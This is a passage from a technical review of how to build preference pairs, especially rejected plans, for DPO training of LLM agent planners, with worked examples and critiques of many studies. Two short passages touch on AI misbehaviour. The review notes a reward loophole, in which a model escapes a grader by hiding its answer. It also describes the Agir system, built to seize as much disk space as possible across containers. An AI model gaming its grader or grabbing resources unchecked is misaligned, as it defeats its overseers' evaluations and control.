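The chosen half of a pair can come from a stronger model or from the model in training. IPR and HPL use expert traces from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ETO also relies on a fixed set of expert traces. Tang et al. and Putta et al. use successful runs from their own agents. Chen et al. take both halves from ChatGPT, so the rejected calls are ChatGPT's mistakes, which the smaller model might not make.

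Expert traces can contain solutions that the model would never find on its own. But if, for example, nearly every chosen output comes from GPT-4 and nearly every rejected one from a small Llama model, training can lower the loss by moving the Llama model toward GPT-4's wording without improving its plans. Running SFT on the expert traces first reduces this difference in style, because the rejected outputs then come from a model that already imitates the expert.

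An expert's choice may also be only one of several good ones. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) places the student model in a state from an expert trace, samples four possible actions and discards any equivalent to the expert's. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected output. This focuses training on actions the student is likely to take and requires no further runs. But the method, as described, doesn't check that the rejected action leads to failure. If the expert in the household task fetched the CD first, *Agentic-DPO* could train the student to avoid finding the lamp first, even though that order also works.

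When the chosen plans come from the model's own successful runs, the model has written both plans in each pair, and its executor has carried out the chosen one at least once. But a task that the model never completes produces no pairs. Tang collected 532 fully successful runs to build ToolGraph, and only 22 were from the banking domain, where the agent improved least among the three domains in the table.

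The model therefore has to be fairly competent before DPO. *Trial and Error* tested this on WebShop with an untrained Llama 2 agent that scored 17.9. DPO on pairs of its own runs lowered the score to 12.5. SFT on its own successful runs raised it to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2. Putta and colleagues likewise ran SFT on 600 successful runs before DPO. These studies differ in model, benchmark and unit of comparison, so we can't tell from their scores whether expert runs or the model's own successful runs are better. But they suggest that a developer without expert traces should begin with SFT on the model's own successful runs.

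Several different plans may succeed from the same state, but training on ordinary pairs doesn't encourage the model to keep all of them likely. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) collects branches from a shared state, labels each by its outcome and trains the model toward a target distribution over all the successful ones. A planner trained this way could keep both the lamp-first and the CD-first plan, which would help in rooms where one of them is impractical.

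### Training without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need pairs of outputs for the same prompt. *LLMOPT* (2024) describes each training example as a prompt, one output and a label of true or false. The loss applies a logistic function to the output's adjusted log-ratio against the reference model, and training makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. A developer can therefore use runs from tasks where the agent always failed or always succeeded, which DPO can use only with a manufactured counterpart.

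*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) applies KTO to multi-turn conversations. In each round, the model produces a batch of conversations, and the method scores each one by adding up the simulated user's feedback. It then labels every reply in the top-scoring conversations as a positive example and every reply in the bottom-scoring ones as a negative example, using the conversation history before each reply as the prompt.

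Applying this procedure to agent runs would bring back the problem of whole traces. All twelve good steps in the long CD run would become negative examples. Even if a successful run began with the same steps, the two effects wouldn't cancel exactly, because KTO doesn't subtract one output's log-ratio from the other's. If a developer ranked runs of many tasks together, the top group would come mostly from easy tasks and the bottom group from hard ones, so a sensible plan for a hard task would count as a bad example. Ranking runs only against others of the same task would correct for difficulty, but that again requires a log with both good and bad runs of each task.

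## Manufacturing rejected plans

The log has no rejected plan for a task the planner solved at the first attempt, and no chosen plan for a task it never solved. Running each task more times supplies some of the missing plans. A planner that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five attempts, and a planner that succeeds 10% of the time has the same chance of at least one success. But at a success rate of 98%, a failure takes 50 runs on average, and the executor may have caused it. Many logs also come from systems that nobody can restart, which rules out more runs.

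When a preference pair is missing one of its plans, the developer can write it. A bad plan is much easier to produce than a good one, because a single change can break a working plan, while fixing a failed plan may take several correct changes. Most methods therefore start from a successful plan and produce a failed one to pair with it. These methods don't help with tasks that the planner never solves, which need a chosen plan from a person or a stronger model.

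### Garbled text in the Agir project

*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson et al., 2025) describes Agir, an agent system whose only goal is to take over as much disk space as it can in a network of containers (isolated software environments). An environment agent explores the containers, a strategy agent (the planner) writes a plan for gaining space, and a code agent turns the plan into a Python program. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is used for all three agents. A run's score is the amount of space it gained.

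The project's documentation, Superior Agents' *The Retraining Process*, sets out how each kind of run becomes training data for DPO:

| Run | Pair for the strategy | Pair for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing freed any space | None | None |
| Some programs freed space and others didn't | None | A program that worked over one that didn't |
| Everything worked the first time | The strategy over a garbled version of it | The program over a garbled version of it |

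Real failures appear only in the code column. Every rejected strategy is nonsense, so the planner never trains on a strategy that made sense and failed. The log did contain such strategies, but the system discarded their runs because they had no successful counterpart. Containers are easy to rebuild, so the developers could have requested several strategies from the same starting state and compared their scores, as MPO does with plans.

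The garbled text comes from sampling at a high temperature. A language model gives every token a score, divides the scores by the temperature $T$, and picks each token with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the sensible next token scores 15 points above each of the others. At $T = 1$, the model picks the sensible token 97% of the time. At $T = 3$, it does so only 0.15% of the time, so the text turns to nonsense almost at once.

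Neither the paper nor the documentation reports how a model performed after this training. Alhajir and colleagues say only that they used DPO in initial tests for ease of use, and they recommend GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares many outputs for the same prompt. In a follow-up paper, *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues tried DPO and two RL methods and found that SFT on successful runs, which needs no rejected plans, was the most stable. In offline tests of one of their models, the first round of SFT raised the average space gained per run from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes.

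### Why nonsense teaches little

Every DPO pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however bad the rejected output is. If the rejected plan is garbled, the margin then grows very quickly. In the example above, each garbled token has a log-probability of about −15 at the normal temperature, so a garbled plan of 40 tokens totals about −600. If training multiplies all the model's scores by 1.07, the log-probability of each garbled token falls by roughly 1, and that of the whole plan by roughly 40. At $\beta = 0.1$, this drop alone gives a margin of about 4, which reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to about 0.018.

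Multiplying the scores has the same effect as sampling at a slightly lower temperature. The planner becomes a little more certain of whatever it already tended to write, good or bad, and this satisfies every garbled pair in the dataset. The gradient then almost vanishes, although the planner has learned nothing about freeing disk space. Its behavior also hardly changes, because the probability of the garbled plan only drops from $e^{-600}$ to $e^{-640}$, and the planner was never going to write that plan.

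The pairs have some use. While their weight is still high, each update also tends to raise the probability of the chosen plan, as SFT would, and likelihood displacement is less of a risk because the two texts are so different. But a developer can get this effect without garbled plans by running SFT on the successful ones.

The DPO loss that Alhajir and colleagues print would teach even less, because it leaves out the reference model. A garbled pair would then start with a margin of $0.1 \times (-40 + 600) = 56$ for a chosen plan with a log-probability of −40, and the gradient would be zero for all practical purposes from the first step. (The training script that Superior Agents describe does load a reference model.)

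Researchers had seen the same pattern in other kinds of contrastive training. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that, for models trained to tell each image apart from many others, the hardest 5% of negatives were both necessary and sufficient for good learning. A review, *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024), gives the usual explanation, that easy negatives already satisfy the margin and so add little to the gradient. It also warns that negatives too close to the correct example make the gradient noisy, and describes a compromise, semi-hard negatives, which are challenging but still clearly worse than the correct example.

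For a planner, a hard negative is a plan that looks sensible for the task but fails because of a planning error. The failed CD plan is a good example, since it leaves out the step of picking up the CD.

### Damaging a plan by program

If a plan is structured, a program can easily introduce plausible errors into it, and a second program can check that those errors matter. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for both steps.

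The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal language for describing planning problems. A domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions available. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. For the household task, "take" could require that the agent and the object are in the same place and that the agent's hand is empty. Its effect would be that the agent holds the object. A problem file describes one task by listing the objects, the starting facts (the CD is on shelf 1) and the goal (the lamp is on, and the agent is at the lamp holding the CD). A classical planner, which is a search program and not a language model, then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

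In this study, the language model writes only the problem file, based on a description in English, and a program called Fast Downward does the planning. The chosen output is a correct reference file, and a program alters that file to make the rejected one. A validator checks the altered file and Fast Downward tries to solve it. Jiang and colleagues keep it only if it has no solution or leads to a substantially worse plan. A file missing the fact that the CD is on shelf 1 would pass this filter. It still looks normal, but the agent can never take the CD, so no plan exists. Language models make errors like this on their own. In a delivery problem Jiang and colleagues describe, the model's file described the package, the truck and the destination correctly but omitted a link between two locations, so the truck couldn't move.

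However, a filter that judges plans by their length can miss an important type of error. If the program deletes "holding the CD" from the goal, the problem becomes easier, and Fast Downward solves it with a shorter plan. The filter would then discard the damaged file, although it contains the misunderstanding behind the failed CD run. This happens because the damage changes the goal. If the developer instead damages a plan and keeps the goal fixed, a validator can apply the effects of each step and find that the agent reaches the lamp without the CD.

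The study doesn't show how much these pairs help, because its table of results has no separate row for DPO. SFT raised the share of valid files that Fast Downward could solve from 9.7% to 80.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Letting the trained model repair its files with feedback from the planner raised this to 80.7%.

Most agents write their plans in ordinary language, which makes it harder to introduce controlled errors. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that score agent runs, uses templates to do this. For complex planning tasks, the templates drop or swap a constraint on budget, time or order, break a dependency between steps, introduce an arithmetic mistake, or replace a name with a similar one. The benchmark discards an edit if it changes the user's request, contradicts a recorded tool reply by accident, or leaves a difference in format or length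 that would make the pair trivial to tell apart. It also has a language model make minimal edits to high-scoring runs. Each edit may change only one thing in the agent's own text and must leave the tool calls and replies as they were.

### Errors written by a stronger model

A strong language model can write errors that no template covers. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *LiteSearch-VL*, used GPT-5 to write wrong next steps for two small Qwen models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, that answer questions about images by searching the web. The correct steps came from about 36,000 released runs of a stronger agent, which contain some 133,000 separate decisions. At each decision, GPT-5 saw the image, the run so far, the correct next step and the final answer. It wrote a wrong step for each of five failure modes that applied:

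- a premature answer, before the agent has enough evidence
- a wrong tool
- a weak query, which uses the right tool with a vague or badly chosen search
- a repeated query, which duplicates an earlier search
- an ignored image, which overlooks evidence in the picture

Khaki and colleagues give GPT-5 several rules for writing the wrong step. The step must match its failure mode, so a "wrong tool" step has to use a different tool from the correct step, and a "weak query" step has to use the same tool. The wrong step must also follow the tool's format, must not contain the correct answer, and should be a mistake that a real small model would make. A validation program then rejects any step that breaks a rule it can check.

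Even so, an audit of the first version found problems in 54% of a fixed sample of records. Two more rules reduced that share to 0%. One required the written reasoning to stay in character, without phrases such as "I might mistakenly", and the other allowed only images that already existed in the run. The full process produced 324,121 pairs, of which about 234,000 were short enough for training.

DPO on these pairs had little effect on scores. The average over four benchmarks rose from 28.4% to 29.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 29.0% to 30.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the confidence intervals before and after overlap widely. The average also gives equal weight to a benchmark with 59 questions and one with 500. Across all 1,240 questions, the smaller model's correct answers fell from 232 to 231, and the larger model's rose from 248 to 254.

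After DPO, the larger model left 76 fewer questions unanswered but answered 64 more incorrectly (362, up from 298). This is odd because the training penalizes premature answers. One possible reason is that repeated and weak queries also appear as rejected steps, and a model can avoid both by searching less and answering sooner. Khaki and colleagues didn't train on the failure modes separately, so their results can't confirm this.

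The validation program also never executes the wrong step, so a "weak query" that still brings up the right web page would stay in the dataset as a mistake. During training, the 2-billion-parameter model collapsed early at $\beta = 0.1$ and a common learning rate, so Khaki and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.3 and cut the learning rate to a fifth.

GPT-5 had to write hundreds of thousands of errors for this dataset, but a developer can reduce the cost by training a smaller model to imitate the stronger one. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which trains models to handle unsafe requests involving images, used Gemini to write 3,000 damaged outputs with five types of error. It then fine-tuned a second model on them to produce more. The final dataset had 18,654 pairs. One error type was omitting an essential tool call, which is similar to omitting a step from a plan.

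A written error can also be too small. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) asked a model to insert errors from a checklist into correct tool calls, so the correct and incorrect calls in each pair differed by only a few tokens. DPO on these pairs failed. The update signal was weak, and the log-probability of the correct calls fell along with that of the incorrect ones. This is likelihood displacement again, and it means the advice to make negatives as hard as possible has limits. A small edit isolates the mistake, but it also makes precautions against displacement, such as an SFT term, more important.

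### Wrong actions from the model itself

The developer can use the planner to generate a mistake instead of inventing one. *Agentic-DPO* rejects an action that the student model would likely take instead of the expert's, so the rejected text is in the student's own style.

The comparison that matters here is with SFT on the same runs in several formats. *Agentic-DPO* writes each action in different ways, for example with renamed tools or a different layout, so that the model learns the decision and not the notation. SFT benefits from this too. The table gives success rates on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop:

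| Qwen3.5 model | SFT | SFT with varied formats | *Agentic-DPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 18.0% | 22.1% | 35.2% |
| 4B | 20.4% | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| 9B | 21.7% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

These gains are much larger than those Khaki and colleagues found, and the 9-billion-parameter model did about as well as the same model after reinforcement learning, which scored 40.0%. *Agentic-DPO* added only 1.9 points on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark where SFT with varied formats had already reached 92.2% with the largest model.

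It's less certain that the rejected actions caused the improvement. The loss contains an SFT term with $\lambda = 0.5$, while $\beta$ is only 0.008. According to the paper's formula for randomly sampled mistakes, the DPO part of the first update is $\beta/(2\lambda)$, or 0.8%, of the SFT part. A correction for length makes it smaller still. On StableToolBench, the 2-billion model scored 83.4% after SFT with varied formats and 90.9% after the full method. Without the SFT term during preference training, it scored 72.5%, so training only on the contrast between chosen and rejected actions seems to have made it worse. Some of the improvement may come from more SFT, focused on steps where the model still makes mistakes. The ablation table has no row for the same extra training without the rejected actions, which would separate the two effects.

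In *Agentic-DPO*'s experiments, sampling two to four actions per step worked better than sampling one, and sampling more than four added little. The method also collects new mistakes from the current model over five rounds, because training on mistakes the model no longer makes helps little. The 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds before it started to overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter model did best after one round.

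A developer can do the same with whole plans, but has to decide when two plans are equivalent. For tool calls, a program can compare the tool's name and arguments. Plans are harder to compare because "take the CD" and "pick up the disc" mean the same thing, and two plans with their steps in a different order may both work. A developer who can run the sampled plans avoids this problem, but the method is then close to MPO and no longer requires manufacturing rejected plans.

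### A model trained to fail

As a planner improves, it produces fewer useful failures, but a second model can be trained to generate them. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi et al., 2025) starts with two copies of the same SFT model, a target agent and a failure agent. The failure agent trains with DPO on pairs of failed runs, with the higher-scoring run as the chosen output, so it learns to produce failures that come close to completing the task. The target agent then trains on three kinds of pairs: expert runs over its own failures, expert runs over the failure agent's failures, and better failures over worse ones. The two agents take turns training for three to five rounds.

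In one example, the task was to buy a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. An agent trained with ETO bought an early search result in the right size without checking the price or whether it was washable, and earned a reward of 0.50. The failure agent compared several products, checked all three requirements and bought a curtain that earned 0.75.

With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the target agent averaged 63.1 over four test sets, compared with 58.4 for ETO. (The paper prints 64.1, but its four scores average 63.1.) With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 66.3, compared with 59.6 for ETO. To check that the gain didn't just come from having a second model, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with another agent trained in the ordinary way. The WebShop score fell from 66.7 to 62.8, about the same as for ETO.

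But the failure agent didn't produce many more near misses on WebShop. Jung and colleagues count a failure as a hard negative if its reward exceeds 0.6, and these made up 25.0% of the failure agent's runs and 22.7% of ETO's. The difference was larger in ScienceWorld, at 14.1% against 5.4%. The failure agent also produced more failures of every kind, and they were more varied, so the gain may come partly from the number and variety of the pairs. It still solved 40% to 50% of the tasks, since training it to prefer better failures also pushes it toward success.

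This method needs partial rewards. ALFWorld scores every failed run 0, so to rank two failed plans there, a developer would have to run each one several times and compare their success rates.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, train a model to be convincingly wrong at mathematics, with RL instead of DPO. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_c r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is broken}\end{cases}$$

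where $r_{\text{quality}}$ comes from a model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and $r_{\text{reasoning}}$ comes from a language-model judge that checks the reasoning for relevance, consistency and fluency. The penalty for a broken format closes a loophole. Without it, the model could be "wrong" simply by writing its answer where the grading program couldn't find it. In the example they print, the quality model gives the manufactured wrong solution 3.34, slightly more than the correct solution's 3.21, while an ordinary wrong solution gets −3.13.

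They then used these solutions as the rejected outputs for three models that had already had RL training. DPO with these convincing errors improved all three models. No other use of wrong solutions did, including DPO with ordinary wrong answers. The gain was modest, about 2% on average across seven benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An answer key reliably identifies wrong solutions in mathematics, but a planner has no such key. A model rewarded for writing convincing plans that are labeled as failures may therefore produce good plans that received that label by chance.

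### Three ways a rejected plan can mislead

The chosen plan for the household task has four steps: find the CD, take the CD, go to the desk lamp and switch on the lamp. Each of these invented rejected plans has a different fault:

| Rejected plan | Fault |
|---|---|
| 1. Take the CD. 2. Go to the desk lamp. 3. Switch on the lamp. | It would probably work. |
| 1. Find the CD. 2. Without picking it up, go to the desk lamp. 3. Switch on the lamp. 4. Look at the CD. | Its wording gives it away. |
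| 1. Find the CD. 2. Take the CD. 3. Go to the microwave. 4. Switch on the microwave. | The planner would never write it. |

A program made the top plan by deleting "find the CD" from the chosen plan. Deleting "take the CD" would have made the plan fail, but most executors will look for a CD before they try to take it, so this plan still works. DPO would train the planner to avoid it anyway. When labels come from real runs, two equally good plans are equally likely to be rejected, so the errors partly cancel over many pairs. A program that always damages plans in the same way repeats the same labeling error. Here the error only teaches the planner to include an unnecessary step. But if the program changes the order of steps, the planner may learn to avoid working plans that deal with the lamp first.

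Near misses carry the same risk. In the curtain example, the failure agent's purchase, as Jung and colleagues describe it, met every requirement in the instruction, but they don't explain why it lost a quarter of the reward. The closer a manufactured failure is to success, the more the pair depends on correct scoring.

The middle plan has a real error, but no sensible planner would write "without picking it up". The planner can tell the two plans apart by this phrase alone, as it can with GPT-5's "I might mistakenly", so the pair saturates almost as fast as one with a garbled plan. The planner can also lower the loss by writing longer plans if every rejected plan has one step fewer than the chosen plan. The failed plan from the original log has neither problem, because it has four ordinary steps, like the plan that worked.

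The source of the text can also be a clue. Di and colleagues took the chosen solutions from the model being trained and the rejected ones from their specialized model, so the two may differ in style as well as correctness. *Agentic-DPO* deals with this by writing both actions in the same randomly chosen format. Without the varied formats, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench fell by 2.9 points on the normal test but by 8.9 points when details such as tool names and argument order were changed.

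The microwave plan is wrong and well written, but it is of little use as a rejected plan if the planner would almost never produce it. Suppose the planner leaves out the step of taking the object in 20% of its plans and sends the agent to the wrong appliance in one plan out of 10,000. Correcting the first error could raise the success rate by up to 20 percentage points, and correcting the second by at most 0.01. Unless training against one error also reduces others, a rejected plan can't help more often than the planner would have made the mistake it contains.

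### Checks on a synthetic set

If the environment can be reset, the developer can run each manufactured plan three times and keep it only if it fails every time. A plan that succeeds in 60% of runs has a 6% chance of being kept, while one that succeeds in 10% has a 73% chance. Without an environment, someone has to read a random sample of the plans. If they find no wrongly rejected plans among 50, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

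A developer can check for surface clues by training a small classifier to pick out the rejected plan in each pair using only features unrelated to planning, such as word count, step count and punctuation. On 100 unseen pairs, guessing would get about 50 right, give or take 5. If the classifier gets 70, the planner can use the same clues.

Some clues are too subtle for such a list. To detect them, the developer can ask the same generator to rewrite 100 working plans without changing what they do, then compute the trained planner's margin between each original and its rewrite. If the planner has learned only about planning, the margins should not consistently favor either version. If they favor the original over its rewrite nearly as often as over a damaged plan, the planner has learned to recognize the generator's style. Passing the chosen plans through the same generator before training removes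 much of the difference in style between chosen and rejected plans.

The developer can sample 300 plans from the SFT planner and sort the bad ones by type to find out which errors are worth manufacturing. An error that never appears in the sample probably has a rate below 1%. The rejected plans can then follow the planner's own mix of errors. The developer can also compare the log-probability per token of the manufactured plans with that of the planner's samples, which makes garbled text obvious, along with many strange but grammatical plans.

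During training, the margin should be recorded separately for each method or type of error. If the margin for one group reaches 4 within a few dozen updates, that group has stopped contributing and was probably too easy. Comparing the DPO model with one trained by SFT on the same chosen plans for the same number of updates shows whether the rejected plans add anything.

Real failures make the best test of the trained planner. Even if the log has only 50 usable pairs with a real failed plan, the developer can leave them out of training and count how often the planner's margin favors the plan that worked. If the planner gets 95% of new synthetic pairs right but only 55% of the real ones, it has mostly learned to recognize manufactured plans.

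## How few pairs are too few

The number of preference pairs is a poor measure of how much a planner can learn from them, because many pairs can come from the same task or contain the same mistake. A developer should also count the distinct tasks and the distinct faults in the rejected plans.

Suppose a log yields 1,000 pairs from only 20 tasks, with 50 pairs per task. Survey statisticians have a formula for clustered data. If each cluster has $m$ examples and two examples from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ examples are equivalent to about $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to 169 independent pairs, and at $\rho = 0.5$ they are equivalent to 39. The formula applies to estimating averages rather than training a model, so it gives only a rough idea of how much clustering reduces the effective number of pairs.

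In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tested DPO on small sets of pairs. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In each DPO pair, the chosen output was Shakespeare's text and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. With 65 pairs from 65 sonnets, DPO raised the score for overlap with the original by 0.28 over SFT. Keeping up to five rejected attempts for each of the same 65 sonnets gave 325 pairs, but no checkpoint trained on them beat the SFT model. The 0.28 gain is only about as large as the variation between sampling seeds, and GPT-2 is far smaller than any useful planner.

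Failures on many different tasks can also come from the same few faults. ALFWorld's training tasks belong to six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. If the planner nearly always fails by forgetting to pick the object up, it may learn only that one correction from 1,000 pairs drawn from 1,000 tasks. A fault behind 1% of failures will appear in an average of three out of 300 pairs, and has a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

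### Overfitting

A planner can fit a small set of pairs by memorizing them. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 on every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 42 million trainable parameters, far more than it needs to memorize which plan won in each of 300 pairs.

Developers usually monitor the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. This accuracy can keep rising while task success stalls or falls, because it only measures how well the planner ranks two given plans. A planner may correctly prefer "take the CD" to "go to desk 1" and still write a different plan that fails.

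In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, the best checkpoint came after a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. For DPO, accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. Xiong and colleagues trained their planner for three passes, so a developer who copies that setting should save several checkpoints from the first pass and test them on real tasks.

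A low training loss doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared ways to choose the rejected output. Pairing the best output with the worst gave the lowest training loss, but models trained on less extreme pairs performed better. MPO also pairs the best plan with the worst, though it picks from only five plans. If plan scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which isn't very extreme.

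Overfitting also changes what the planner writes. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that an overfitted model suppresses even the good parts of rejected outputs, which makes its own outputs less varied. It may also suppress the token that ends a reply, which makes outputs longer. A planner with this problem might add pointless steps after completing the task. Another sign of overfitting is a memorized plan used for the wrong task, such as going to the desk lamp when the task is to cool an apple.

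To check whether the planner is copying training plans, a developer can sample ten plans for each of 50 development tasks and count how many match a training plan in everything but the object's name. Some copying is fine, since "find it, take it, go to the lamp" works for many objects. It becomes a concern if the share of copies rises and the success rate doesn't.

### DPO at several dataset sizes

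Most measurements of how DPO improves with more data come from chat and mathematics, not from planners. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained models on math reasoning with subsets of a 16,500-pair dataset. The best 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2% on easy problems and 2.3% on hard ones. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the hard problems was within 0.65% of the 60% reached with the full dataset. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found no significant difference between 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs, which scored 80.6, 80.9 and 80.3 on one of its measures.

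*Decomposing the Delta* selected its 1,000 pairs from a pool more than 16 times as large, choosing those with the biggest difference in reasoning quality. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selected from a larger pool, and its subsets beat the full dataset in 88% of comparisons. A developer whose log holds only 1,000 pairs can't be this selective, so those pairs may not be enough.

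Adding more pairs doesn't always improve performance. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) trained models on growing shares of a dataset, using three random seeds. Performance generally improved with more data, but it dipped at around 60% and differed noticeably between seeds. A developer who compares one run on 300 pairs with one run on 600 could easily see a drop in performance that has nothing to do with the number of pairs.

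More pairs can also do harm. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed unnecessary steps from agent traces and used DPO on sets of 986 to 4,446 pairs to favor the shortened traces over the originals. When training started from the same SFT model, only the largest set made it diverge, apparently because the shortened traces in that set were too unlike what the model would write. Training was more stable after SFT on traces shortened in the same way.

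*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the starting model mattered more than the number of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 42.8% accuracy when SFT on its own correct answers came before DPO, but 37.1% without that stage. The two versions used similar numbers of pairs, 28,747 and 26,661 respectively.

### Better plans or more plans

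Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the chosen or the rejected reply in a pair matters more. They collected five replies of different quality for each of 41,633 prompts and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. When the rejected reply was always the worst, improving the chosen reply from low quality to the best raised the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen reply was always the best, changing the rejected reply from high quality to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

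For a planner, this suggests using any spare runs to confirm that the chosen plans work reliably. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) goes further and drops a pair if the model being trained can now write something better than the chosen output. But neither study used plans. A slightly worse chat reply is still useful, while a plan with one missing step may fail every time, so the rejected output may matter more for a planner than for chat.

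Pan and colleagues also show why the rejected half can contribute so little when the model being trained writes the rejected outputs itself and nobody checks whether they are bad. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about 0.5, so the update is proportional to $\nabla \log \pi(p_w) - \nabla \log \pi(p_l)$. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the model's own outputs is zero because probabilities sum to one. The rejected term therefore averages to zero, leaving SFT on the chosen outputs. In their experiment, DPO of this kind scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and further SFT on the chosen outputs scored 35.8. The two were within a point on four other benchmarks.

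Pairs from agent runs are different because the rejected plans are the ones that failed. If the planner succeeds at a task with probability $S$ and fails with probability $F = 1 - S$, the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over its failed plans is $\nabla \log F$, which isn't zero. The average over its successful plans is $\nabla \log S$. The first DPO updates on independently drawn pairs therefore follow

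$$\nabla \log S - \nabla \log F = \nabla S\left(\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{F}\right)$$

The $1/S$ comes from the chosen plans and the $1/F$ from the rejected ones. At a success rate of 90%, failures contribute nine times as much to the average update as successes do. At 10%, the ratio is reversed. Failed plans are therefore most useful for a planner that is already good, but such a planner's log has the fewest of them. These ratios describe an average over many pairs, and with 50 pairs the actual update may be mostly noise.

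Experiments that compare DPO with SFT on the same material have had mixed results. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains agents for formal reasoning, further SFT matched or beat DPO on most measures with a 4-billion-parameter model. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points over SFT, but this comparison doesn't include further SFT. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in code. SFT on only the chosen half of each pair did as well as the best method that used both halves, while DPO collapsed, partly because its models wrote past the end of the gap. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found DPO worse than SFT, but it used the same learning rate for both, and DPO usually needs a lower one.

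### A study of trace selection for code agents

The closest thing to a controlled study of small agent datasets uses SFT, not DPO. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with LoRA on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 traces of agents fixing software bugs. The traces were chosen at random, from only those that fixed the bug, or by highest quality score. Scores were higher for traces with few repeated errors, few steps, varied actions and good use of what the agent had read. Models of this size solve only about 1% of the usual test tasks, so Han measured the loss on held-out traces instead of task success.

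Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 traces lowered the loss by about 12.7%. Doubling it again lowered the loss by 6.5% for random traces and 9.1% for high-scoring ones. Choosing high-scoring traces instead of random ones changed the loss by less than 1% at 500 and 1,000 traces, which wasn't statistically significant. Keeping only the traces that fixed the bug didn't help at 500 traces either, although about half of the random traces had failed.

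At 2,000 traces, the advantage of the high-scoring set grew to 3.6% and became significant ($p = 0.016$). Han interprets this as a sign that quality matters more as the dataset grows. However, the test traces for this comparison were the top 10% by the same quality score. On randomly chosen test traces, the two models had nearly equal losses (0.3943 when trained on high-scoring data and 0.3939 when trained on random data). On low-scoring test traces, the model trained on high-scoring data did worse (0.4269 against 0.4190). The filter seems to have improved the model only at predicting traces like the ones it selected.

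The null results at 500 traces are also weak evidence that quality doesn't matter. Each test set had 200 traces, and the loss varied much more from trace to trace than between the models. Han estimates that detecting a difference of 0.7% would take about 2,800 test traces, but the standard formula, with the spread Han reports, gives about 7,000 per model. Han's statistical test also treats the two sets of losses as independent, although both come from the same 200 traces. A paired test would have been more sensitive.

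None of the 16 trained models produced a correctly formatted tool call in Han's format test. Han attributes this to the training data, in which such calls made up at most 3% of the turns. The best model had cut the loss by 59%, so a large drop in loss doesn't guarantee output that the surrounding software can use.

The exact gain per doubling doesn't carry over to DPO, which has a different loss and different data. The warning about rare behavior still applies, and DPO makes it more serious. If both plans in every pair use the correct format, DPO has no contrast in format to learn from, so the planner has to learn the format in SFT, before DPO begins. Han's results are also a reason to measure task success directly whenever the planner can complete some tasks.

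### Six tasks out of 134

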